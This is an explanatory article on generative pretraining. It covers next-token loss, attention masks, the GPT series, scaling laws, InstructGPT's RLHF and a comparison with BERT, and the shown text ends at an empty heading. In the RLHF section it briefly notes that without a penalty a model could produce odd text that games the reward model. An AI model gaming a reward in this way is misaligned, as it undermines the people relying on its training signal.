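# Generative pretraining: how next-token prediction became the core of language models

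## What is generative pretraining, and how does predicting the next token train a model?

Generative pretraining is a way of building language models in which a neural network first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large corpus of text. Developers then adapt the network to a particular use. The corpus needs no labels, because the right answer at every step is the token that comes next in the text. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2018 and named its GPT models after it, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and most of today's chatbots and coding assistants began as one. Researchers still dispute whether next-token prediction is enough for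 general capability.

### The problem in 2018

At the start of 2018, a typical language system learned a single task from examples that people had labelled by hand. Labelled examples were scarce, while unlabelled text was almost unlimited. RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, had 2,490 examples. Each task also tended to have its own network design. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) tested their pretrained word features on six tasks by attaching them to six different networks, including one for answering questions and another for working out which phrases refer to the same thing. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pointed out that computer vision developers had already stopped training most networks from scratch. Those developers instead took a network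 that others had trained on a large photograph collection and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of their own task.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the June 2018 OpenAI paper by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues that introduced the first GPT, describes two obstacles to doing the same with text. Nobody knew which training objective produced the most reusable knowledge, and there was no agreed way to transfer that knowledge to a new task.

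Several groups already had parts of an answer. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one step at a time, to predict what comes next, then fine-tuned it on labelled documents. Pretraining the LSTM to reproduce its input instead worked slightly better on film reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described a model trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Peters and colleagues built ELMo, which fed the internal states of frozen LSTM language models to task networks as extra features. Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT fine-tuned the same LSTM for each of six classification tasks, and with 100 labelled film reviews it matched training from scratch on 1,000. Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) contributed the architecture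 in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. They removed the transformer's encoder and trained the remaining decoder as an ordinary language model.

### From text to a loss

Before training, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. For the first GPT, Radford and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. After 40,000 merges, common words are single tokens and rare words consist of several.

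Next-token prediction rests on an identity of probability theory. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The identity is exact, so a model with the right probability for every next token would also have the right probability for every possible text. The identity also holds when the tokens are taken in reverse order. Peters and colleagues trained LSTMs in both directions and found roughly equal perplexities, with the backward one slightly lower. But only the forward order lets a model continue a text from its beginning.

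At each position the network outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is called both cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

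Take the sentence "The dog barked loudly" and treat each word as one token. Nothing precedes "The", which leaves three predictions to score. Suppose the model gives the tokens that actually follow these probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| The dog | barked | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| The dog barked | loudly | 0.125 | 2.079 |

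The product of the three probabilities is 1/64, the joint probability of the last three tokens given the first. The negative logarithms add up to 4.159, so the loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386, and the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, though it gave "dog" a probability above 1/4 and "loudly" one below it.

It helps to check whether a table reports perplexity or log-perplexity. Liu and colleagues label one model's score of 2.47 as log-perplexity in one table and as perplexity in another. If the first label is right, as seems likely, the model's perplexity was about 11.8.

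Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. For one prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next. For "loudly" the slope is 0.125 − 1 = −0.875, which pushes its score up more strongly than the slope of −0.5 does for "dog". Training pushes down the score of every other token in the vocabulary in proportion to the probability the model gave it. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate how each weight affects the loss, and the optimiser then moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual text more probable. Nobody labels grammar, facts or sentiment for the network, and whatever its weights come to encode about them, they encode because it lowers the loss.

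### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer converts each token's number into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns each position's vector into the scores for the next token.

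Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation, and later models largely kept their form of attention. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for how much the first should draw on the second. The layer divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. Without this scaling, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, long vectors would produce large scores and push the softmax into a region where the gradients almost vanish. The softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output at a position is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and the causal mask written as M, a layer computes:

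softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M) V

The causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. It holds 0 where a position may look and minus infinity where it may not. For the three input tokens of the example it looks like this, with a row for each position that gathers information and a column for each position it might gather from:

| | The | dog | barked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| dog | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
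| barked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a blocked position gets a weight of exactly zero. If all the permitted scores were equal, the weights would be 1, 0 and 0 in the first row; ½, ½ and 0 in the second; and ⅓ each in the third. The network adds the mask after the scaling and before the softmax, as *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) specifies. Encoders omit the mask so that every position draws on the text on both sides, an approach Google's BERT later used.

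The mask lets a single pass train the model at every position. For the input "The dog barked", the target is the same text shifted by one place, "dog barked loudly". All the input tokens are available from the start, so the network computes the three predictions together, and the mask ensures that the prediction of "barked" depends only on "The dog". Without the mask, the network could copy "barked" from the next input slot. The training loss would fall to almost nothing, but the model would be useless for writing, because there would be no next token to copy.

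A recurrent network processes a sequence of n tokens in n successive steps, while a self-attention layer needs only a constant number, as Vaswani and colleagues noted. The self-attention layer can therefore do much more of its work in parallel, although its total computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Radford and colleagues trained the first GPT on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, which gives more than 32,000 predictions per weight update.

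In generation, the model has to produce text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a decoding rule picks one, and the software appends it to the input and runs the model again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, but this can miss the most probable text. For example, if the first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, the pair has probability 0.18, while a first token with 0.4 followed by one with 0.9 gives 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once; Liu and colleagues kept four. Other systems draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, which makes the text more varied. Under any of these rules, the model predicts from its own earlier output rather than the real text it had in training, so an early mistake stays in the context for everything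 that follows.

### The first GPT

Radford and colleagues built the first GPT on the decoder-only transformer of Liu and colleagues, which had already handled long texts well. In the Wikipedia experiments, the version with an encoder could not learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens, while the decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000, where memory ran out. The first GPT had 12 layers, 12 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) in each layer, and about 117 million weights. The researchers trained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance, because they wanted long unbroken passages. The corpus behind ELMo was about as large, but its compilers had shuffled the sentences, which destroyed the connections between them.

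In pretraining the quantity to maximise was the log probability of the text, with Θ for the weights and a window of k earlier tokens as context:

L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

This objective is the loss from above with the sign reversed and without averaging. Training went through the books 100 times and took a month on eight graphics processors, according to OpenAI's announcement. The model reached a perplexity of 18.4 with a vocabulary of roughly 40,000 tokens.

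Fine-tuning then started from the pretrained weights. For a labelled example with tokens x₁ to xₘ and label y, the network takes the last layer's vector at the final token, and one new linear layer with a softmax turns it into a probability for each label. The supervised objective is the log probability of the correct labels:

L₂ = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ)

Radford and colleagues did not use it alone. They kept next-token prediction running on the task's own text as an auxiliary term, with a weight λ of 0.5:

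L₃ = L₂ + λ × L₁

A problem remained with tasks whose inputs have a structure, such as a pair of sentences, since the model had only ever processed continuous text. Earlier work had built a new network on top for each such task. Radford and colleagues rewrote the inputs as single sequences instead, with special tokens to mark the start, the end and the boundaries between parts:

| Task | Token sequence | How the answer comes out |
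|---|---|---|
| Classification | The text as it stands | Linear layer on the final vector |
| Entailment: does the hypothesis follow from the premise? | Premise, delimiter, hypothesis | Linear layer on the final vector |
| Similarity of two sentences | Both orders of the pair, each with a delimiter | Sum of the two final vectors, then the linear layer |
| Multiple-choice questions | Document, question, delimiter and one candidate answer, repeated for each answer | One score per sequence, then a softmax across the answers |

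The only new parameters were the linear layer and the delimiter vectors, and three passes over the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

The fine-tuned model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. On GLUE, a benchmark that combines several language tasks, it scored 72.8 against a previous best of 68.9. Some of the largest gains came on tasks that need more than one sentence of context. The best score rose from 77.6% to 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on questions from school reading exams. The model fell short of the previous best on three datasets: RTE (56.0% against 61.7%), a paraphrase dataset, and a set of film-review sentences, where a byte-level LSTM still had the highest score.

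How much of this did pretraining contribute? Radford and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time and averaged the results over eight tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 74.7 |
| No pretraining | 59.9 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 |
| No auxiliary term in fine-tuning | 75.0 |

Without pretraining, the average score fell by 14.8 points, a relative drop of about 20%, although the paper prints it as "14.8%". The size of the drop varied by task. The score fell from 82.0 to 30.9 on one sentence-similarity dataset and from 45.4 to 18.9 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. On RTE it fell by little more than two points, perhaps because the full model was barely above chance there.

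The LSTM result is harder to interpret because Radford and colleagues compared their 12-layer transformer with a single-layer LSTM. The 5.6-point gap therefore reflects depth and size as well as architecture. Still, the pretrained LSTM beat the transformer without pretraining by more than nine points, so pretraining mattered more than the choice of network on these tasks.

On average, the model scored slightly higher without the auxiliary term. The term helped on the entailment tasks and on matching duplicate questions, but it hurt on the other four tasks. Radford and colleagues concluded that larger datasets benefit from the term and smaller ones do not, although it also helped on RTE, a tiny entailment dataset.

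### Tasks without fine-tuning

The ablations show that pretraining helps, but not why. Radford and colleagues suspected that the model had already learned to perform many of the tasks because doing so helped it predict text. To test this, they devised zero-shot probes, which are ways of getting answers from the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

To classify the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, they appended the word "very" and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, taking the likelier one as the model's prediction. For reading-exam questions, they chose the answer with the highest average log probability per token, given the document and the question. To judge whether a sentence was grammatical, they applied a threshold to its average log probability. For ambiguous pronouns, they replaced the pronoun with each possible referent and chose the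 one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

The sentiment probe was right about 80% of the time, which OpenAI described as on par with classic baselines. Networks with random weights did no better than chance under the same heuristics, so the ability had to come from training. It also improved steadily during pretraining. An LSTM's scores on the probes fluctuated more, which Radford and colleagues took as a sign that the transformer's design helps with transfer.

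Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had found a hint of this a year earlier. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy by setting a threshold on the single sentiment unit of their review model. But they had found that unit by fitting a classifier to labelled reviews, and the model had trained on little except product reviews. The 2018 model had trained on novels, and the sentiment probe took its answer directly from the next-token probabilities. This was the first sign, though a modest one, that a general text predictor had learned tasks by itself. On the reading exams, the probe still scored below a simple sliding-window baseline, and OpenAI relied on fine-tuning for all its headline results until GPT-2 in 2019.

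## How did text prediction come to replace task-specific training?

In 2019, OpenAI tested what its pretrained model GPT-2 could do from a prompt alone. Many of the first scores were poor. Over the next four years, developers combined the same approach with much larger models and a comparatively small amount of further training to build general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Tasks written as text

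In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that training on one task at a time produced narrow experts, and that nobody could build enough datasets by hand to train a generalist. The two most ambitious attempts at multitask training had combined 10 and 17 dataset-objective pairs. If each pair counts as one example of a task, a system might need hundreds or thousands of pairs.

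A system for a single task estimates p(output | input). A system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English paragraph might need a translation or a summary. Some earlier designs built the task into the network, for example with a separate encoder for each task, but language can also specify the task. A translation example can be a single sequence containing the instruction "translate to french", the English text and the French text. Producing the French text is then ordinary next-token prediction.

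This led Radford and colleagues to a claim about the training objective. Take a sequence of tokens t₁ to tₙ that ends with the desired output:

supervised loss = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over the output tokens only

pretraining loss = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over all tokens

The supervised objective is the same as the unsupervised one, but evaluated only on the output part of the sequence. A model that reaches the global minimum of the unsupervised loss gives the right probabilities at every position, including those in the output. It therefore also minimises the supervised loss, even though no one labelled the answer tokens.

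The argument doesn't establish whether training gets near that minimum. A network has limited capacity, and answers to any one task make up a tiny share of web text, so it can lower its average loss for a long time by improving on everything else. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. The text also has to contain examples of the tasks. Radford and colleagues expected the web to supply them, and found English pages that quoted a French phrase and then translated it.

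### GPT-2

To gather such demonstrations, Radford and colleagues built a corpus called WebText from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping links with a score of at least 3 from other users' votes. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 GB. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. They then trained four models, the largest of which is GPT-2, and tested them without fine-tuning:

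| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 24 | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 36 | 10.9 | 40.3 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 8.6 | 35.8 |
| Best earlier result | | 99.8 | 46.5 |

In the LAMBADA benchmark, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 and raised accuracy from 19% to 52.7%. Most of its wrong answers were sensible continuations that did not end the sentence, because nothing in the prompt showed that the next word had to be the last.

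GPT-2 could also answer questions without training on examples of the task. On CoQA, a set of question-and-answer conversations about documents, it scored 55 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, while people score 89. GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. It often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

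GPT-2 did worse on other tasks. Radford and colleagues prompted it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. The summaries scored 21.4 on an average of word-overlap measures, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the prompt the score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did steer the model towards the task. In translation, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from English to French. It scored 11.5 from French to English, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Even that surprised the researchers, because they had filtered out non-English pages and found only 10 MB of French left in the training data. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions from Natural Questions, while the smallest model did not exceed 1%. The researchers judged the zero-shot performance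 far from usable in practice.

### Loss and compute

All four models still underfitted WebText, and the scores generally improved with size. How much would more scale buy? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law. With C for the training compute and C₀ for a constant:

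L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, a reduction of about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and the perplexity from 20.1 to 14.5. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. The formula assumes enough data and the best division of compute between model size and training length.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trend within the range they tested, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The law is a fit to measurements, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental settings and that no universal theorem guarantees them. The law also directly predicts only the average loss, not any particular ability.

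Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most extra compute on larger models and little on extra data. OpenAI built GPT-3 accordingly, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3) and outperformed GPT-3 and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

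### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's basic design and tested whether a larger model would be better at picking up a task from the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the 2,048-token context, usually 10 to 100. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the most probable continuation is that word's French translation. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

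Examples solved GPT-2's difficulty with LAMBADA. Given a few passages with a blank at the end and the missing word filled in, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, against 76.2% zero-shot. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so the benefit of examples depended on size. Several of GPT-2's weak results also improved:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, few-shot | Best other system in 2020 |
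|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 55 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 4.1 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

Brown and colleagues suspected that the French-to-English comparison favored GPT-3, because the rival result was probably not the state of the art. GPT-3's success was clearer on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it scored 71.2% without searching any documents, compared with 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million.

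With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, three-digit numbers with 80.2%, and five-digit numbers with only about 10%. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit problems only about half the time, so accuracy rose much more sharply with model size than the smooth fall in loss would suggest. Memorisation explains little of GPT-3's accuracy, since the researchers found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like calculation errors.

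Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. When they inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8.3% of the time with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with many. Ordinary text rarely contains this puzzle, which suggests that GPT-3 learned some of the task from the prompt. The ability to translate, however, must come largely from pretraining. Brown and colleagues thought that most tasks fall between these two cases.

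GPT-3 also failed clearly at some tasks. It restored only 0.4% of words spelled backwards, perhaps partly because its tokens usually span several letters. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller versions did no better than guessing and the full model did only somewhat better. On high-school reading exams it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%, so prompting had not yet replaced fine-tuning as the way to get the highest score.

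A bug in the filter had also left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored each benchmark without the suspect examples. Most scores barely changed, but the researchers marked two as possibly inflated.

Brown and colleagues also warned that scaling might run into the limits of the pretraining objective. The loss weights every token equally, regardless of how much it matters to the meaning of a sentence. Useful assistants may need to act towards a goal rather than just predict text, and a model trained only on text lacks experience of the physical world. They expected pure prediction to hit limits and suggested learning objectives from people, reinforcement learning and training on images. OpenAI took up all three within three years.

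### From continuing text to following instructions

A base model continues a document, and the most likely continuation may not be what the user wants. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. Few-shot prompts helped, but the user had to supply the examples.

Instruction tuning addresses this by fine-tuning the model on many instructions paired with good responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, now on text in which a request leads to an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, known as RLHF, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The work had three steps:

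1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted its weights to raise the scores.

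For a pair of answers in step 2, the loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model assigns an 88% probability to that preference. In step 3, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when the new model's probabilities moved far from those of the fine-tuned model. Without this penalty, the new model could learn to produce odd text that happened to score well.

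Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Contractors whose judgements had not been used in training had similar preferences. The test measured how well the models handled requests from OpenAI's customers, so a small model could be preferred for doing what the user asked, even if it contained less knowledge than the large one.

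The choice of instructions mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The public datasets lean towards classification and short answers, which made up about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

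The extra training made InstructGPT worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing next-token prediction on the original pretraining data into step 3, much as the first GPT had kept a prediction term during fine-tuning.

### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

If human feedback mostly changes how a model responds, the base model should already have the knowledge. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the version with RLHF averaged 74.0%. Individual scores moved in both directions, falling from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics and rising from 58.3% to 71.7% in chemistry. Some of these tests are short, though, and the microeconomics drop amounts to four questions out of 30.

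The prompts included worked examples that showed the GPT-4 base model the answer format. Written answers would have been harder to compare fairly because their prompts favoured a model that follows instructions. Human feedback substantially improved results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. The exam result therefore supports only the conclusion that post-training added little to multiple-choice exam performance. The full GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th.

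Pretraining had also become more predictable. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast its final loss on a body of internal code by fitting this curve to runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rates on most problems in a programming test, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

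Training on human feedback made the base model's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. The pretraining loss encourages calibration. If an answer is right with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. A reward based on which answer people prefer does not encourage calibration in this way. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, OpenAI found that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and that post-training made the match significantly worse.

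*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. This result compares two generations of model, so it does not contradict the loss of calibration that OpenAI measured within a single generation.

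OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose mixing training examples from two mathematics benchmarks into the pretraining data, so GPT-4's 92.0% on one of them, GSM-8K, is not a purely few-shot result. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) points out that the exam sets were also unavailable to outsiders. The researchers instead gave GPT-4 an exam from their own university. It scored 24 of 40 points, 3.5 more than GPT-3.5 and about the same as the average student, though the graders knew which answers were GPT-4's.

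### How much of the progress came from data?

With so little disclosed, outsiders could not tell how much of each new model's improvement came from better text and how much from better design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han separated the two in a small experiment with public materials. They took an open model recipe and a public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from a copy of WebText to UltraFineWeb, a collection of useful pages that a trained classifier selected from far larger web scrapes.

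Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because the models had trained on different text and comparing their losses would not have been fair. They then looked at how much compute each combination of data and model needed to reach the same score. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and changes to the model gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

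These figures apply to a training budget of 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, the largest in the experiment. GPT-3 took more than 30,000 times as much, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to absorb poor text. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, so a large model must train on the same text many times, which hurts performance. The main value of the model changes may be that they made very large training runs stable and affordable, which the 3.7-fold figure does not measure.

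## Why did next-token prediction overtake masked prediction, and what competes with it now?

In October 2018, four months after the first GPT, Google researchers published BERT, a network of almost the same size that learned by filling in hidden words. It beat GPT on every task in their comparison, and models of its kind are still strong at classification and search. Next-token prediction took over because it produces a model that can write and take its tasks as text. Developers then scaled such models much further.

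### How BERT learns

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that GPT's causal mask is less than ideal for judging whole sentences. They thought it could be very harmful for tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, where context from both sides is crucial. In "the bank of the river", for example, "river" settles the meaning of "bank" but comes after it.

Since a network without the mask could copy the answer, Devlin and colleagues hid some of the words, as in a school gap-filling exercise. For each training text:

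1. The software selects 15% of the token positions at random.
2. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.
3. The network, a transformer encoder with attention in both directions, reads the altered text and predicts the original token at each selected position.

With M for the set of selected positions, the loss is:

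masked loss = −(1/|M|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | altered text), summed over the positions i in M

A text of 512 tokens gives about 77 predictions, with roughly 61 at masked positions, 8 where a random token replaces the original and 8 where the token is unchanged. If the software masks "barked" in "The dog barked loudly", the network can use both "The dog" and "loudly" to recover it.

The random and unchanged tokens are there because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. Since any visible token may have been replaced, the network has to keep a useful vector for all of them. The exact proportions made little difference to fine-tuned accuracy. When Devlin and colleagues used the mask token every time, accuracy on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, went from 84.2% to 84.3%. The change mattered more when they froze the network and used its vectors as features for recognising names, where the score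 fell from 94.9 to 94.0.

BERT also trained on a second task, next-sentence prediction. Each input joined two stretches of text. The second followed the first in half the inputs and came from elsewhere in the corpus in the other half, and the network had to predict which was the case. Devlin and colleagues added this task because entailment and question answering depend on how two texts relate. Fine-tuning worked much as it did for GPT.

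### How much of BERT's lead came from masking?

Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two. It averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks, against 75.1 for GPT, and a larger version with 340 million parameters averaged 82.1. These averages leave out one faulty dataset. The official GLUE scores, which include it, were 72.8 for GPT and 80.5 for the larger BERT.

The two models differed in more than the training task. BERT's corpus added Wikipedia to the novels, for 3.3 billion words against 800 million, and its batches were four times as large. To isolate the effect of the task, Devlin and colleagues retrained the smaller BERT from left to right on the same data:

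| Pretraining | MNLI (entailment) | QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | MRPC (paraphrase) | SST-2 (sentiment) | SQuAD (finding answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, with next-sentence prediction | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. The left-to-right model scored about 10 points lower on SQuAD and 9 lower on paraphrases, but less than 2 lower on each of the other tasks. It also kept its causal mask during fine-tuning, so on SQuAD it had to mark the start and end of an answer without seeing what came next. Adding a recurrent layer that read in both directions raised the SQuAD score to 84.9, so much of the deficit on that task came from the model's inability to see later words when it was used, not from what it had learned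 in pretraining.

### Why developers chose next-token prediction anyway

Next-token prediction gets a training signal from every token processed, compared with about 18% of tokens for the form of masked prediction that Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) used in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* The practical advantage is smaller than this difference suggests. Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged slightly more slowly but overtook left-to-right training on MNLI almost immediately.

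The ability to write mattered more. An encoder has no natural way to continue a text because it produces exactly as many outputs as it has inputs. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) made an encoder write by adding three mask tokens to the end of a text, having the encoder fill in the first, and repeating the process. A next-token model doesn't need this workaround, because generating text repeats the task it was trained on.

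Prompts also suit next-token prediction because a question followed by an empty space for the answer looks like an unfinished document. GPT-3's in-context learning depended on this resemblance. A masked model is trained mostly to fill short gaps in otherwise complete text. Wang and colleagues considered masked models unsuitable for prompting straight after pretraining, so they left them out of their main test of it.

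The causal mask also reduces the computation needed for generation. A token's keys and values do not change when later tokens arrive, so the software can store them and run the network only on the newest position. Starting from a single token, the network then processes 1,000 positions in 1,000 steps of generation. Without storage, it would process one position at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of 500,500. In a network with attention in both directions, each new token changes the vectors of all the earlier ones, so stored results go out of date.

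These advantages don't show that next-token prediction teaches a network more about language. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as the larger BERT. Weller and colleagues note that few developers built new encoders after the field turned to GPT-style models, so many people still use encoders from around 2019. The smaller BERT had 90 million downloads in March 2025. Comparisons between a recent GPT-style model and an old encoder therefore also reflect differences in size, data and several years of engineering.

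### What happens when the comparison is fair?

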